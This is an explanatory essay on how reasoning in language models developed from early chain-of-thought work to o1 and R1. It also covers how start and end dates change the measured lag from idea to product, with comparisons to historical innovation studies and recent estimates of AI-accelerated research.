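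The researchers had hoped for the opposite. They described the solution as "scratch space" that would let the model adapt its computation to the problem. They suspected that each wrong step led to more mistakes in the text that followed. GPT-2 also had trouble using good steps. When they gave a version with 0.7 billion parameters an entire human-written solution except for the final answer, it got only about 40% right, although the answer often followed immediately from the text.

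Anyone who tried written reasoning on a model like this would have had good reason to give up on the method. But Hendrycks and colleagues did not test written steps on the largest GPT-3 model. They prompted it with eight problems and their final answers, leaving out the solutions for lack of space, and the model scored 5.2%.

The later threshold of around 100 billion parameters for chain-of-thought prompting is a rough estimate, because Wei and colleagues tested no GPT-3 model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, no LaMDA model between 68 and 137 billion, and no PaLM model between 62 and 540 billion. The threshold also applies only to prompting, since a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned by Cobbe and colleagues had already benefited from written steps and a calculator.

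Training data mattered as well as the number of parameters. In the MATH experiments, a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters and the extra mathematical training scored 5.4%, while a GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters and no such training scored 5.2%, so the extra training had about the same effect as a 130-fold increase in size. The threshold is therefore best understood as the point at which models trained on the data of that time made few enough mistakes per step for the steps to help.

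### An ability that nobody had measured

A large enough model existed by May 2020, and no further technical advance was needed during the 20-month gap that followed. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, the researcher Matuschak treats this gap as a case study in AI risk, because a publicly released model turned out to be much more capable than people had thought. He takes it as a sign that developers may not be able to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before release.

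AI Dungeon players had noticed the ability within about two months, but researchers took longer to measure it. Wei and colleagues probably tested later versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, so their scores do not show exactly what the original model could have done with the same prompts.

### Why prompting did not lead straight to o1

The idea of training on correct answers was available by March 2022, when *STaR* appeared, but early methods of this kind stopped improving after a few rounds. Weak models may have been part of the reason. At the start of training, GPT-J solved very few grade-school math problems, whereas R1-Zero could already solve some of the much harder AIME problems and so had far more correct solutions to learn from.

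The training method could also matter. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) compared a *STaR*-like method with the algorithm used for R1. They trained a transformer from scratch on an artificial language in which certain strings of letters can be replaced by a single letter. The model then had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, the ordinary sequence of replacements was too long to fit, so the model had to combine steps. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", the model can replace "bae" with "a" directly.

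The *STaR*-like method, which trained only on successful attempts, improved faster than R1's algorithm at first but then stalled, while R1's algorithm kept improving. The researchers could check every replacement and found that successful attempts often included invalid ones. The *STaR*-like method copied these too. R1's algorithm compared successes with failures on the same problem, which discouraged replacements that were more common in the failures.

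This toy task cannot show how much of the 2.6 years was spent finding better algorithms. Some of that time was spent on other things. If OpenAI made its main advance in 2023, as TechCrunch reported, at least eight months passed before it released o1-preview.

### Small models that reason

Since 2025, much smaller models have learned to reason, so reasoning does not require a huge number of parameters. DeepSeek made several of them by distillation, training small models on text written by its larger model R1.

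GPT-2's largest version happens to be the same size as the smallest of these models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested the small model before and after distillation, using 500 problems from the MATH test set:

| Model with 1.5 billion parameters | MATH score |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, writing a solution first (2021) | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, before distillation | 51.7% |
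| Qwen2.5-Math, after distillation from R1 | 84.9% |

Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated that, if trends continued, a model would need 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. They argued from this that progress would require new algorithms and not just larger models, which was broadly right. But most of the improvement in the table came before any distillation from R1. Qwen2.5-Math had been trained on far more and better mathematical text than GPT-2, possibly including some of the test problems.

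Distillation made a larger relative difference on the AIME. In the same retest, the small model scored 11.3% before distillation and 28.7% after. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5%, far higher than GPT-4o.

Small models seem to need a great many long solutions to learn from. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports results for models fine-tuned on a small, carefully chosen set of them. One with 32 billion parameters reached 87.0% on MATH, but one with 1.5 billion reached only 42.6%, compared with 81.8% for DeepSeek's distilled model of that size. The two small models had different starting points, so the number of solutions may not explain the whole gap.

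### Same size, same training, different results

Small models can also improve through reinforcement learning, but some improve much more than others. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave identical training to two models with 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and Meta's Llama-3.2. The models trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

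Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. From the start, Qwen had been more likely to check its results, backtrack from failing approaches, set subgoals and work backwards from the target. Llama rarely did these things, and even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters seldom backtracked.

To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on examples of them, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before applying reinforcement learning. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen, even when all the example solutions were wrong, as long as they showed the right habits. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left it at about 30% to 35%, so writing more was not enough by itself.

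The researchers also got Llama to match Qwen by further pretraining it on mathematical web pages selected for these habits. The experiment covers only one game and two model families, but it is good evidence that pretraining can decide whether reinforcement learning works. Neither size nor the algorithm can explain the original gap, because both were the same for the two models.

### Does training create reasoning or draw it out?

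If a model needs the right habits before reinforcement learning begins, the training might only make it use them more often. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that no later training can bring out a capability that a model never acquired in pretraining.

The best-known evidence comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

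pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Single-attempt scores therefore miss much of what a model can occasionally do.

Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, since 24 of the 25 very hard grade-school problems that one base model solved had at least one correct solution with sound reasoning. By contrast, a model distilled from R1 consistently solved more problems than its base model.

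Other results show the same pattern. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) includes a small distilled model that went through unusually long reinforcement learning. Its AIME score rose from 29.3% to 52.6% with one attempt per problem, but barely changed with 64 attempts, going from 79.8% to 79.2%. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the base model could solve all 29 problems that training had apparently fixed when given 64 attempts at each. The paper also found that longer training can add a modest amount of new reasoning ability.

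Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the benefit without any training. Their method raises the probability of each complete response to the fourth power, which favours responses the base model was already likely to produce. Suppose one solution has a probability of 40%, and three others, which share a different opening, have 20% each. After the change, the first has a probability of 84%. Applying the same power to one token at a time would instead favour the shared opening, because its total probability is 60%.

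Listing every possible response is infeasible, so the method repeatedly rewrites a response from a random point and tends to keep the likelier version. On 500 MATH problems, it raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% that reinforcement learning achieved. It generated about nine times as many tokens, but *Power-SMC* (2026) later made this kind of sampling 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

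This is less impressive than it looks, because making each token choice less random had alone brought the base model to 69.0%. The trained model also averaged only 671 tokens per response, so the comparison is weak evidence about models that reason for thousands of tokens.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the method on AIME problems, which are harder, with two Qwen models and found no consistent gain. They then had a base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the benefit of training. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% by itself.

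*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a stronger effect, in which fixing the first two tokens can bring a base model close to its trained counterpart. Both results suggest that much of the ability was already in the base models. But the substituted 4% of tokens also mattered. The substitutions nearly doubled the length of the responses, and Zhang and colleagues could not get the same benefit by inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules.

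The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from the artificial language. With 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of the test problems and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to simplify logic circuits. The new procedures still combined steps from pretraining, and whether they appeared depended on how the model had learned those steps during pretraining.

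*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving simple skills can be enough to create complex ones. This could happen because small gains at each step compound, as in Gwern's explanation of why written steps help. If a solution takes 50 independent steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% increases the chance of a correct solution from about 0.5% to 61%, which a user would see as a new ability.

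Part of the dispute is therefore about what it means for a solution to be "in" the base model. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in a strict sense nearly every solution is already there. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution with enough attempts, and *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also warns against treating success over many attempts as a perfect measure of ability. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers the reasonable compromise that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence. On either view, reinforcement learning needs abilities from pretraining to build on, and the networks of 2016 and 2017 had very few.

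### Why small models do not settle what was possible in 2017

Today's small reasoning models depend on things that did not exist in 2017, so they don't show that such a model was possible all along. Distilled models learn from R1, which is far larger. Llama's examples in the Countdown experiment came from Claude. Even base models may have been trained on reasoning written by other models, which could be why an opening such as "Alright" works so well.

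Although these models have relatively few parameters, developers now commonly pretrain them on trillions of tokens. Ling and colleagues had about 100,000 algebra problems, and the transformer appeared a month after their paper.

A fairer test would train a model with 1.5 billion parameters only on text from before 2017, then apply modern reinforcement learning. If the model learned to reason, the early ideas had mainly lacked better methods and more computation. If it failed, they had probably lacked better text as well. Gandhi and colleagues came closest to this test when they used web pages to improve Llama, but they relied on a model with 32 billion parameters to identify the useful habits in those pages.

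## How the start date changes the measured lag

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The idea behind it was then between two and a half and eight and a half years old, depending on the starting point. In this table, each paper's starting date is the day it first appeared online.

| Starting point | First public | Years to o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive computation time (Graves) | 29 March 2016 | 8.5 |
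| Written solutions to algebra problems (Ling and colleagues) | 11 May 2017 | 7.3 |
| GPT-3 users' discovery of prompted steps | By 17 July 2020 | 4.2 |
| Verifiers (Cobbe and colleagues) | 27 October 2021 | 2.9 |
| Scratchpads (Nye and colleagues) | 30 November 2021 | 2.8 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting (Wei and colleagues) | 28 January 2022 | 2.6 |
| STaR (Zelikman and colleagues) | 28 March 2022 | 2.5 |

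The lag is 3,089 days (8.46 years) when measured from adaptive computation time (ACT) and 958 days (2.62 years) when measured from the chain-of-thought paper. These are the oldest and newest of the five usual candidates for the start date, so the longest lag is 3.2 times the shortest.

The last four dates in the table fall within five months of one another, so choosing among them hardly changes the lag. Whether to start before or after GPT-3 matters more. Anyone who accepts Schmidhuber's claims can start earlier still. His report *On Learning to Think* gives a lag of 8.8 years, and his 2012 paper on self-delimiting networks gives about 12.

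### Moving the end date

The end date is also debatable. The earliest plausible one is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it often wrote out its working on maths problems without a special prompt. By that standard, written reasoning reached the public ten months after the chain-of-thought paper. But ChatGPT was a reasoning model only in the broadest sense, since OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length.

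There are also reasons to choose a later date. The full o1 came out in December 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 and its training method in January 2025. In August 2025, GPT-5 made reasoning part of ChatGPT's default setting, which switched automatically between quick answers and longer ones.

| End date | Years from ACT | Years from chain-of-thought prompting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 6.7 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
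| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Full o1, 5 December 2024 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 8.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 9.4 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The later end dates add three to eleven months to the lag. Moving the start from ACT to chain-of-thought prompting shortens it by 5.8 years, regardless of the end date. The ratio between the two lags changes with the end date, so it is a poor way to summarise the disagreement.

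These end dates are close together because they are all product releases. A different kind of end point can change the measured lag as much as a different start date. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) tracked papers on topics such as fairness and privacy, which took more than eight years on average to reach a patent but one year to reach a code repository.

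Widespread use can come later than a first release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years. In healthcare, systems that match human accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training of doctors.

The lag for ACT may not have ended. The figure of 8.5 years assumes that the idea was variable computation in general, which o1 has. If the idea was Graves's halting unit, which no widely used product is publicly known to have adopted, the lag had reached 10.7 years by early December 2026. The closest candidate for an end point is the gate in Ouro, which derives from the halting unit but saves no computation.

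### The argument for long timelines

Lags like these come up in debates about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people at most intellectual work. One argument for a late date is that such AI needs an idea that current systems lack, and that new ideas take years to mature.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the report on deployment cited above, makes a cautious version of this argument. It says that overcoming the limits of current AI could take many years if it requires a major conceptual breakthrough. Some new methods help much more at large scale, so small experiments may not reveal their value. Developers must also adapt a new method to existing hardware and software.

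Writing out steps lowered GPT-2's scores but raised those of the largest PaLM model, which fits the point about scale well.

But the argument's forecast depends heavily on the lag. If the missing idea appears on 1 January 2027, it reaches a product in the middle of 2035 with a lag of 8.5 years, or in August 2029 with a lag of 2.6 years. Both lags come from the history of the same product, o1, so a forecaster cannot choose between them from that history alone.

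Both forecasts also assume that nobody has published the idea yet. If it was published in mid-2019, it would reach the market around the start of 2028 even with the longer lag. That is earlier than an idea published in 2027 would reach it with the shorter lag.

Long lags in fact make it more likely that the idea already exists. If important ideas appear at a steady rate and each takes the same time to mature, then

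ideas published but not yet in use = ideas per year × lag in years.

If one such idea appeared each year, about eight or nine would be waiting to reach the market with a lag of 8.5 years, and two or three with a lag of 2.6 years. The rate of one a year is invented, but at any steady rate the number waiting is the rate times the lag. Products based on these ideas would arrive at one a year with either lag, so a longer lag delays each idea but does not make breakthroughs reach the market less often.

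Ideas that will only work years later are hard to recognise. When Hendrycks and colleagues called for new algorithms in March 2021, they had already tried written solutions without success. The idea was then almost four years old, and it was one of those o1 would rely on. Three and a half years later, OpenAI reported that o1-preview scored 85.5% on problems from the group's benchmark.

This is not unusual. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) points out that only a minority of researchers pursued the approach now dominating AI for decades, while most had dismissed it. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023), a study of patents that cite research on human–computer interaction, found that researchers have often moved on from an idea by the time industry takes an interest. Researchers had also moved on from ACT by the time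 industry took an interest in it.

Lu and colleagues also offer a better argument for long timelines than the one based on lags. They report that each breakthrough, from the image-recognition network AlexNet to large language models, made room for more new ideas, but those ideas then ran out faster. If the next breakthrough has to combine ideas that the current approach has not absorbed, a field that converges on one approach may be using up the ideas it needs. In the formula above, the number of ideas per year would fall, so progress could slow without a longer lag.

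The original argument therefore needs a stronger first premise, that advanced AI requires an idea nobody has published in any form. It is hard to see how anyone could establish this in advance.

### Twenty-four years or three

Economists faced the problem of start dates long before language models existed. In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, Enos (1962) measured the time from invention to first commercial use for nine ways of "cracking" oil, or splitting its heavy molecules to make petrol.

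The first was the Burton process, which went into commercial operation in 1913. Two English chemists had patented cracking under pressure in 1889. Around 1910, the refinery manager William Burton and his assistant specified which part of the crude oil to crack and designed the apparatus. The lag is 24 years if measured from the patent and three years if measured from Burton's contribution, and the ratio between these two lags is larger than for o1.

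Enos also listed two inventions for one other process. The nine lags in his table average 12.1 years when measured from the earlier invention in both cases, and 8.7 years when measured from the later one. (He prints an average of 12.8 years for the nine, which does not match his own figures.) He called his selection of inventions "quite arbitrary".

The choice of start date can reverse a trend. Measured from the earlier inventions, the Burton process took 24 years and the eight later processes averaged 10.6, so innovation seems to have sped up. Measured from the later inventions, Burton's took three years and the others averaged 9.4, so innovation seems to have slowed down. Comparisons between lags therefore have to use the same dating rule throughout. A forecaster who dates reasoning models from the chain-of-thought paper but an older technology from its first theoretical description would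 find that AI ideas mature unusually fast even if they don't.

Enos also collected lags for 35 other products and processes, from the spinning jenny to xerography. Their average is 13.6 years, but a few very long lags raise it, including 79 years for the fluorescent lamp and 56 for the gyrocompass. The median is eight years. The short lags include one year for Freon refrigerants and three years each for DDT and the long-playing record.

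Whether reasoning models developed quickly by historical standards depends almost entirely on the start date. A lag of 8.5 years for o1 would be ordinary in this list, since 20 of the 35 innovations took less time, but a lag of 2.6 years would be shorter than all of them except Freon's.

The fairest comparison would use the rule for this list, which dates each invention from the earliest conception of a product "in substantially its commercial form". For reasoning models, that is probably either the scratchpad paper's proposal to train on rewards for correct answers or STaR, so the lag would be 2.5 to 2.8 years. But Enos may not have applied the rule consistently. He dates the fluorescent lamp from 1859 and the gyrocompass from Foucault's work in 1852, starting points that seem closer to first principles than to commercial products. Dating reasoning models from ACT is a similar choice.

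He also noticed that the interval seemed shorter when inventors tried to market their own inventions than when they only revealed a general concept. The verifier paper fits this pattern, since several of its authors went on to build o1 within three years. However, a general concept usually comes before a detailed design, so the lag measured from it would be longer even if the inventors' involvement made no difference.

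Klein (1977), in *From Invention to Commercialization*, reports that more than half of 20 major chemical innovations took ten years or more. Klein's figures come from case histories collected by Jewkes, as do many of those in the list of 35, so the two studies partly count the same inventions and are not fully independent evidence for long lags.

### Two studies that looked back over different spans

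In the 1960s, two US government agencies disagreed about where new technology comes from, partly because they looked back over different periods. The Department of Defense's Project Hindsight studied what had made 20 weapon systems better than their predecessors. Its teams looked back about 20 years, identified 710 contributing events, and concluded that basic science had played only a small part.

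The National Science Foundation, which funds basic science, then commissioned a study called TRACES. It traced civilian innovations such as the contraceptive pill and the video recorder back as far as the 1850s. About 70% of the events it found were "non-mission" research, meaning research done without a particular application in mind. Such research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

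Research behind magnetic ferrites, materials used in early computer memory, began with crystal chemistry in 1895, and the first commercial use came in the early 1950s. Hindsight's 20-year window would have left out at least the first three decades of that history. Across the TRACES cases, it would have missed the 70% of non-mission research and the 38% of research aimed at an application that took place more than 20 years before the innovation.

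The same thing can happen with o1. A researcher who looked back five years from its release would start in September 2019 and find the GPT-3 users, the verifiers, the scratchpad and chain-of-thought prompting, but miss ACT and the 2017 rationales. The researcher might reasonably conclude that reasoning models came from large language models and the people who experimented with them. Someone who looked back ten years would also find the two earlier works and conclude that the field had spent most of a decade developing an older idea.

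Besides the length of their windows, the two studies differed in their subjects and in how they classified research. Hindsight examined improvements to existing kinds of weapon, while TRACES examined new civilian products, which probably depend more on recent science. Hindsight's events became rarer further back in its 20-year window, which suggests that a somewhat longer window would not have added many.

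Each agency also got the answer that suited it. The dispute has never quite ended. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit the Defense Department's results before they could have an effect. That seems too harsh, since the agencies asked different questions and both answers could be right. But the dispute is a good reason to check who chose the start date. For instance, Schmidhuber's history of reasoning models begins with work from his own laboratory.

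### Ideas that failed or are still waiting

Both government studies started from successful technologies and worked backwards, and every lag in the table for o1 was measured the same way. This method leaves out ideas that never became products. Enos acknowledged that all the cracking processes he studied had been very successful, because he had chosen them for their success.

The omission could be large. Enos noted that an innovation can fail at any of many separate steps, such as finding money, building a plant and creating a market. If ideas had to pass ten independent stages, with a 90% chance of passing each, only about 35% would reach the market, and a study of products would miss the other 65%.

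Ideas that have not yet become products cause a different problem. Suppose researchers publish ten ideas in 2016. Four become products after two, four, six and eight years, an average of five. The other six are still not products at the end of 2026, more than ten years later, and some may never be. If Graves's halting unit is one of the six, recording its lag as 8.5 years would wrongly count it as deployed.

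Lags measured from recent ideas are especially misleading because the slower ideas are not yet in the data. Any idea from 2022 that had reached a product by the end of 2026 did so in less than five years, so lags can seem to be getting shorter when nothing has changed. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* warns of a similar problem with patents, because recent papers have had little time to attract citations. Even so, it cites a finding that the average lag between scientific papers and the patents citing them rose from about eight years in the 1990s to about 15 in 2018.

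Statisticians call these unfinished cases right-censored. Survival analysis, which *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* uses, can include them, and would record the halting unit's lag as at least 10.7 years. Applying it to AI ideas in general would first require a list of ideas chosen without knowing which had succeeded.

Without such a list, o1 is a single observation. The seven lags in the first table do not count as seven observations, because they all end with the same product. In a simple model where every idea has the same constant chance of reaching a product each year, an observed lag of 2.6 years is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true average lag of anywhere from about eight months to 100 years.

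To show that advanced AI cannot come soon, the long-timelines argument also needs lags to be reliably long, not just long on average. Nine of the 35 innovations that Enos collected took five years or less. The *International AI Safety Report* itself says that conceptual breakthroughs are too rare to forecast easily from past trends, and that sudden large improvements are unlikely but cannot be ruled out.

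### When the research itself speeds up

Past lags are a guide to future ones only if research continues at a similar pace, and there is now good evidence that it has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures of AI ability clearly accelerated at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. If reasoning models caused the acceleration, an idea that took years to reach deployment made later progress faster.

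More recently, AI has begun to speed up AI research directly. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

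The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

Still, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He adds that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

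Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that publicly available models are also quickly getting better at AI research, and that their abilities in this area are becoming harder to measure.

If the whole process from idea to product now runs twice as fast, the 8.5-year lag becomes about 4.2 years and the 2.6-year lag becomes 1.3. But time spent waiting for larger models might not shrink as much as time spent on research. About 4.2 of the 8.5 years passed before GPT-3 existed. If that wait stayed the same and the rest took half as long, the total would still be more than six years.

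The time that researchers themselves spend could shrink much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to double the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI improves through more computing power and through better methods, and only the methods are speeding up, so they must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

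pace of new methods ∝ √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments).

If computing power for experiments grows no faster, developing new methods two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much work from researchers. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easiest discoveries come first, but she stresses that her estimate could be much too high or too low. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

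A tenfold speed-up would have affected some parts of o1's history more than others. The 20 months between GPT-3 and the chain-of-thought paper might have shrunk to two, because the paper needed only an idea and tests on an existing model. Long training runs would have shortened much less.

The acceleration could also compound. Before the METR assessment, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) noted that some economic models predict that automating AI research would compress many years of progress into months. As an illustration, suppose that research now runs at twice its old pace and that the pace doubles again every year. After T years, the field has done

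2(2ᵀ − 1) / ln 2

years' worth of work at the old pace. Work that once took 8.5 years would take about two, and work that once took 2.6 years would take about 11 months. The difference between the two lags would shrink from almost six years to about one, so the choice of start date would matter much less to a forecast.

This calculation assumes that AI speeds up every stage, including the search for new ideas. The assessment provides little evidence on that point, because it mostly measured progress on tasks with clear answers within the current approach. Someone who thinks that advanced AI needs a fundamentally different approach could accept all of METR's figures and still expect a long wait for the idea behind it. But they would struggle to justify adding another 8.5 years for development, because AI already seems to be speeding up the kind of work needed to test and refine a published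 idea.
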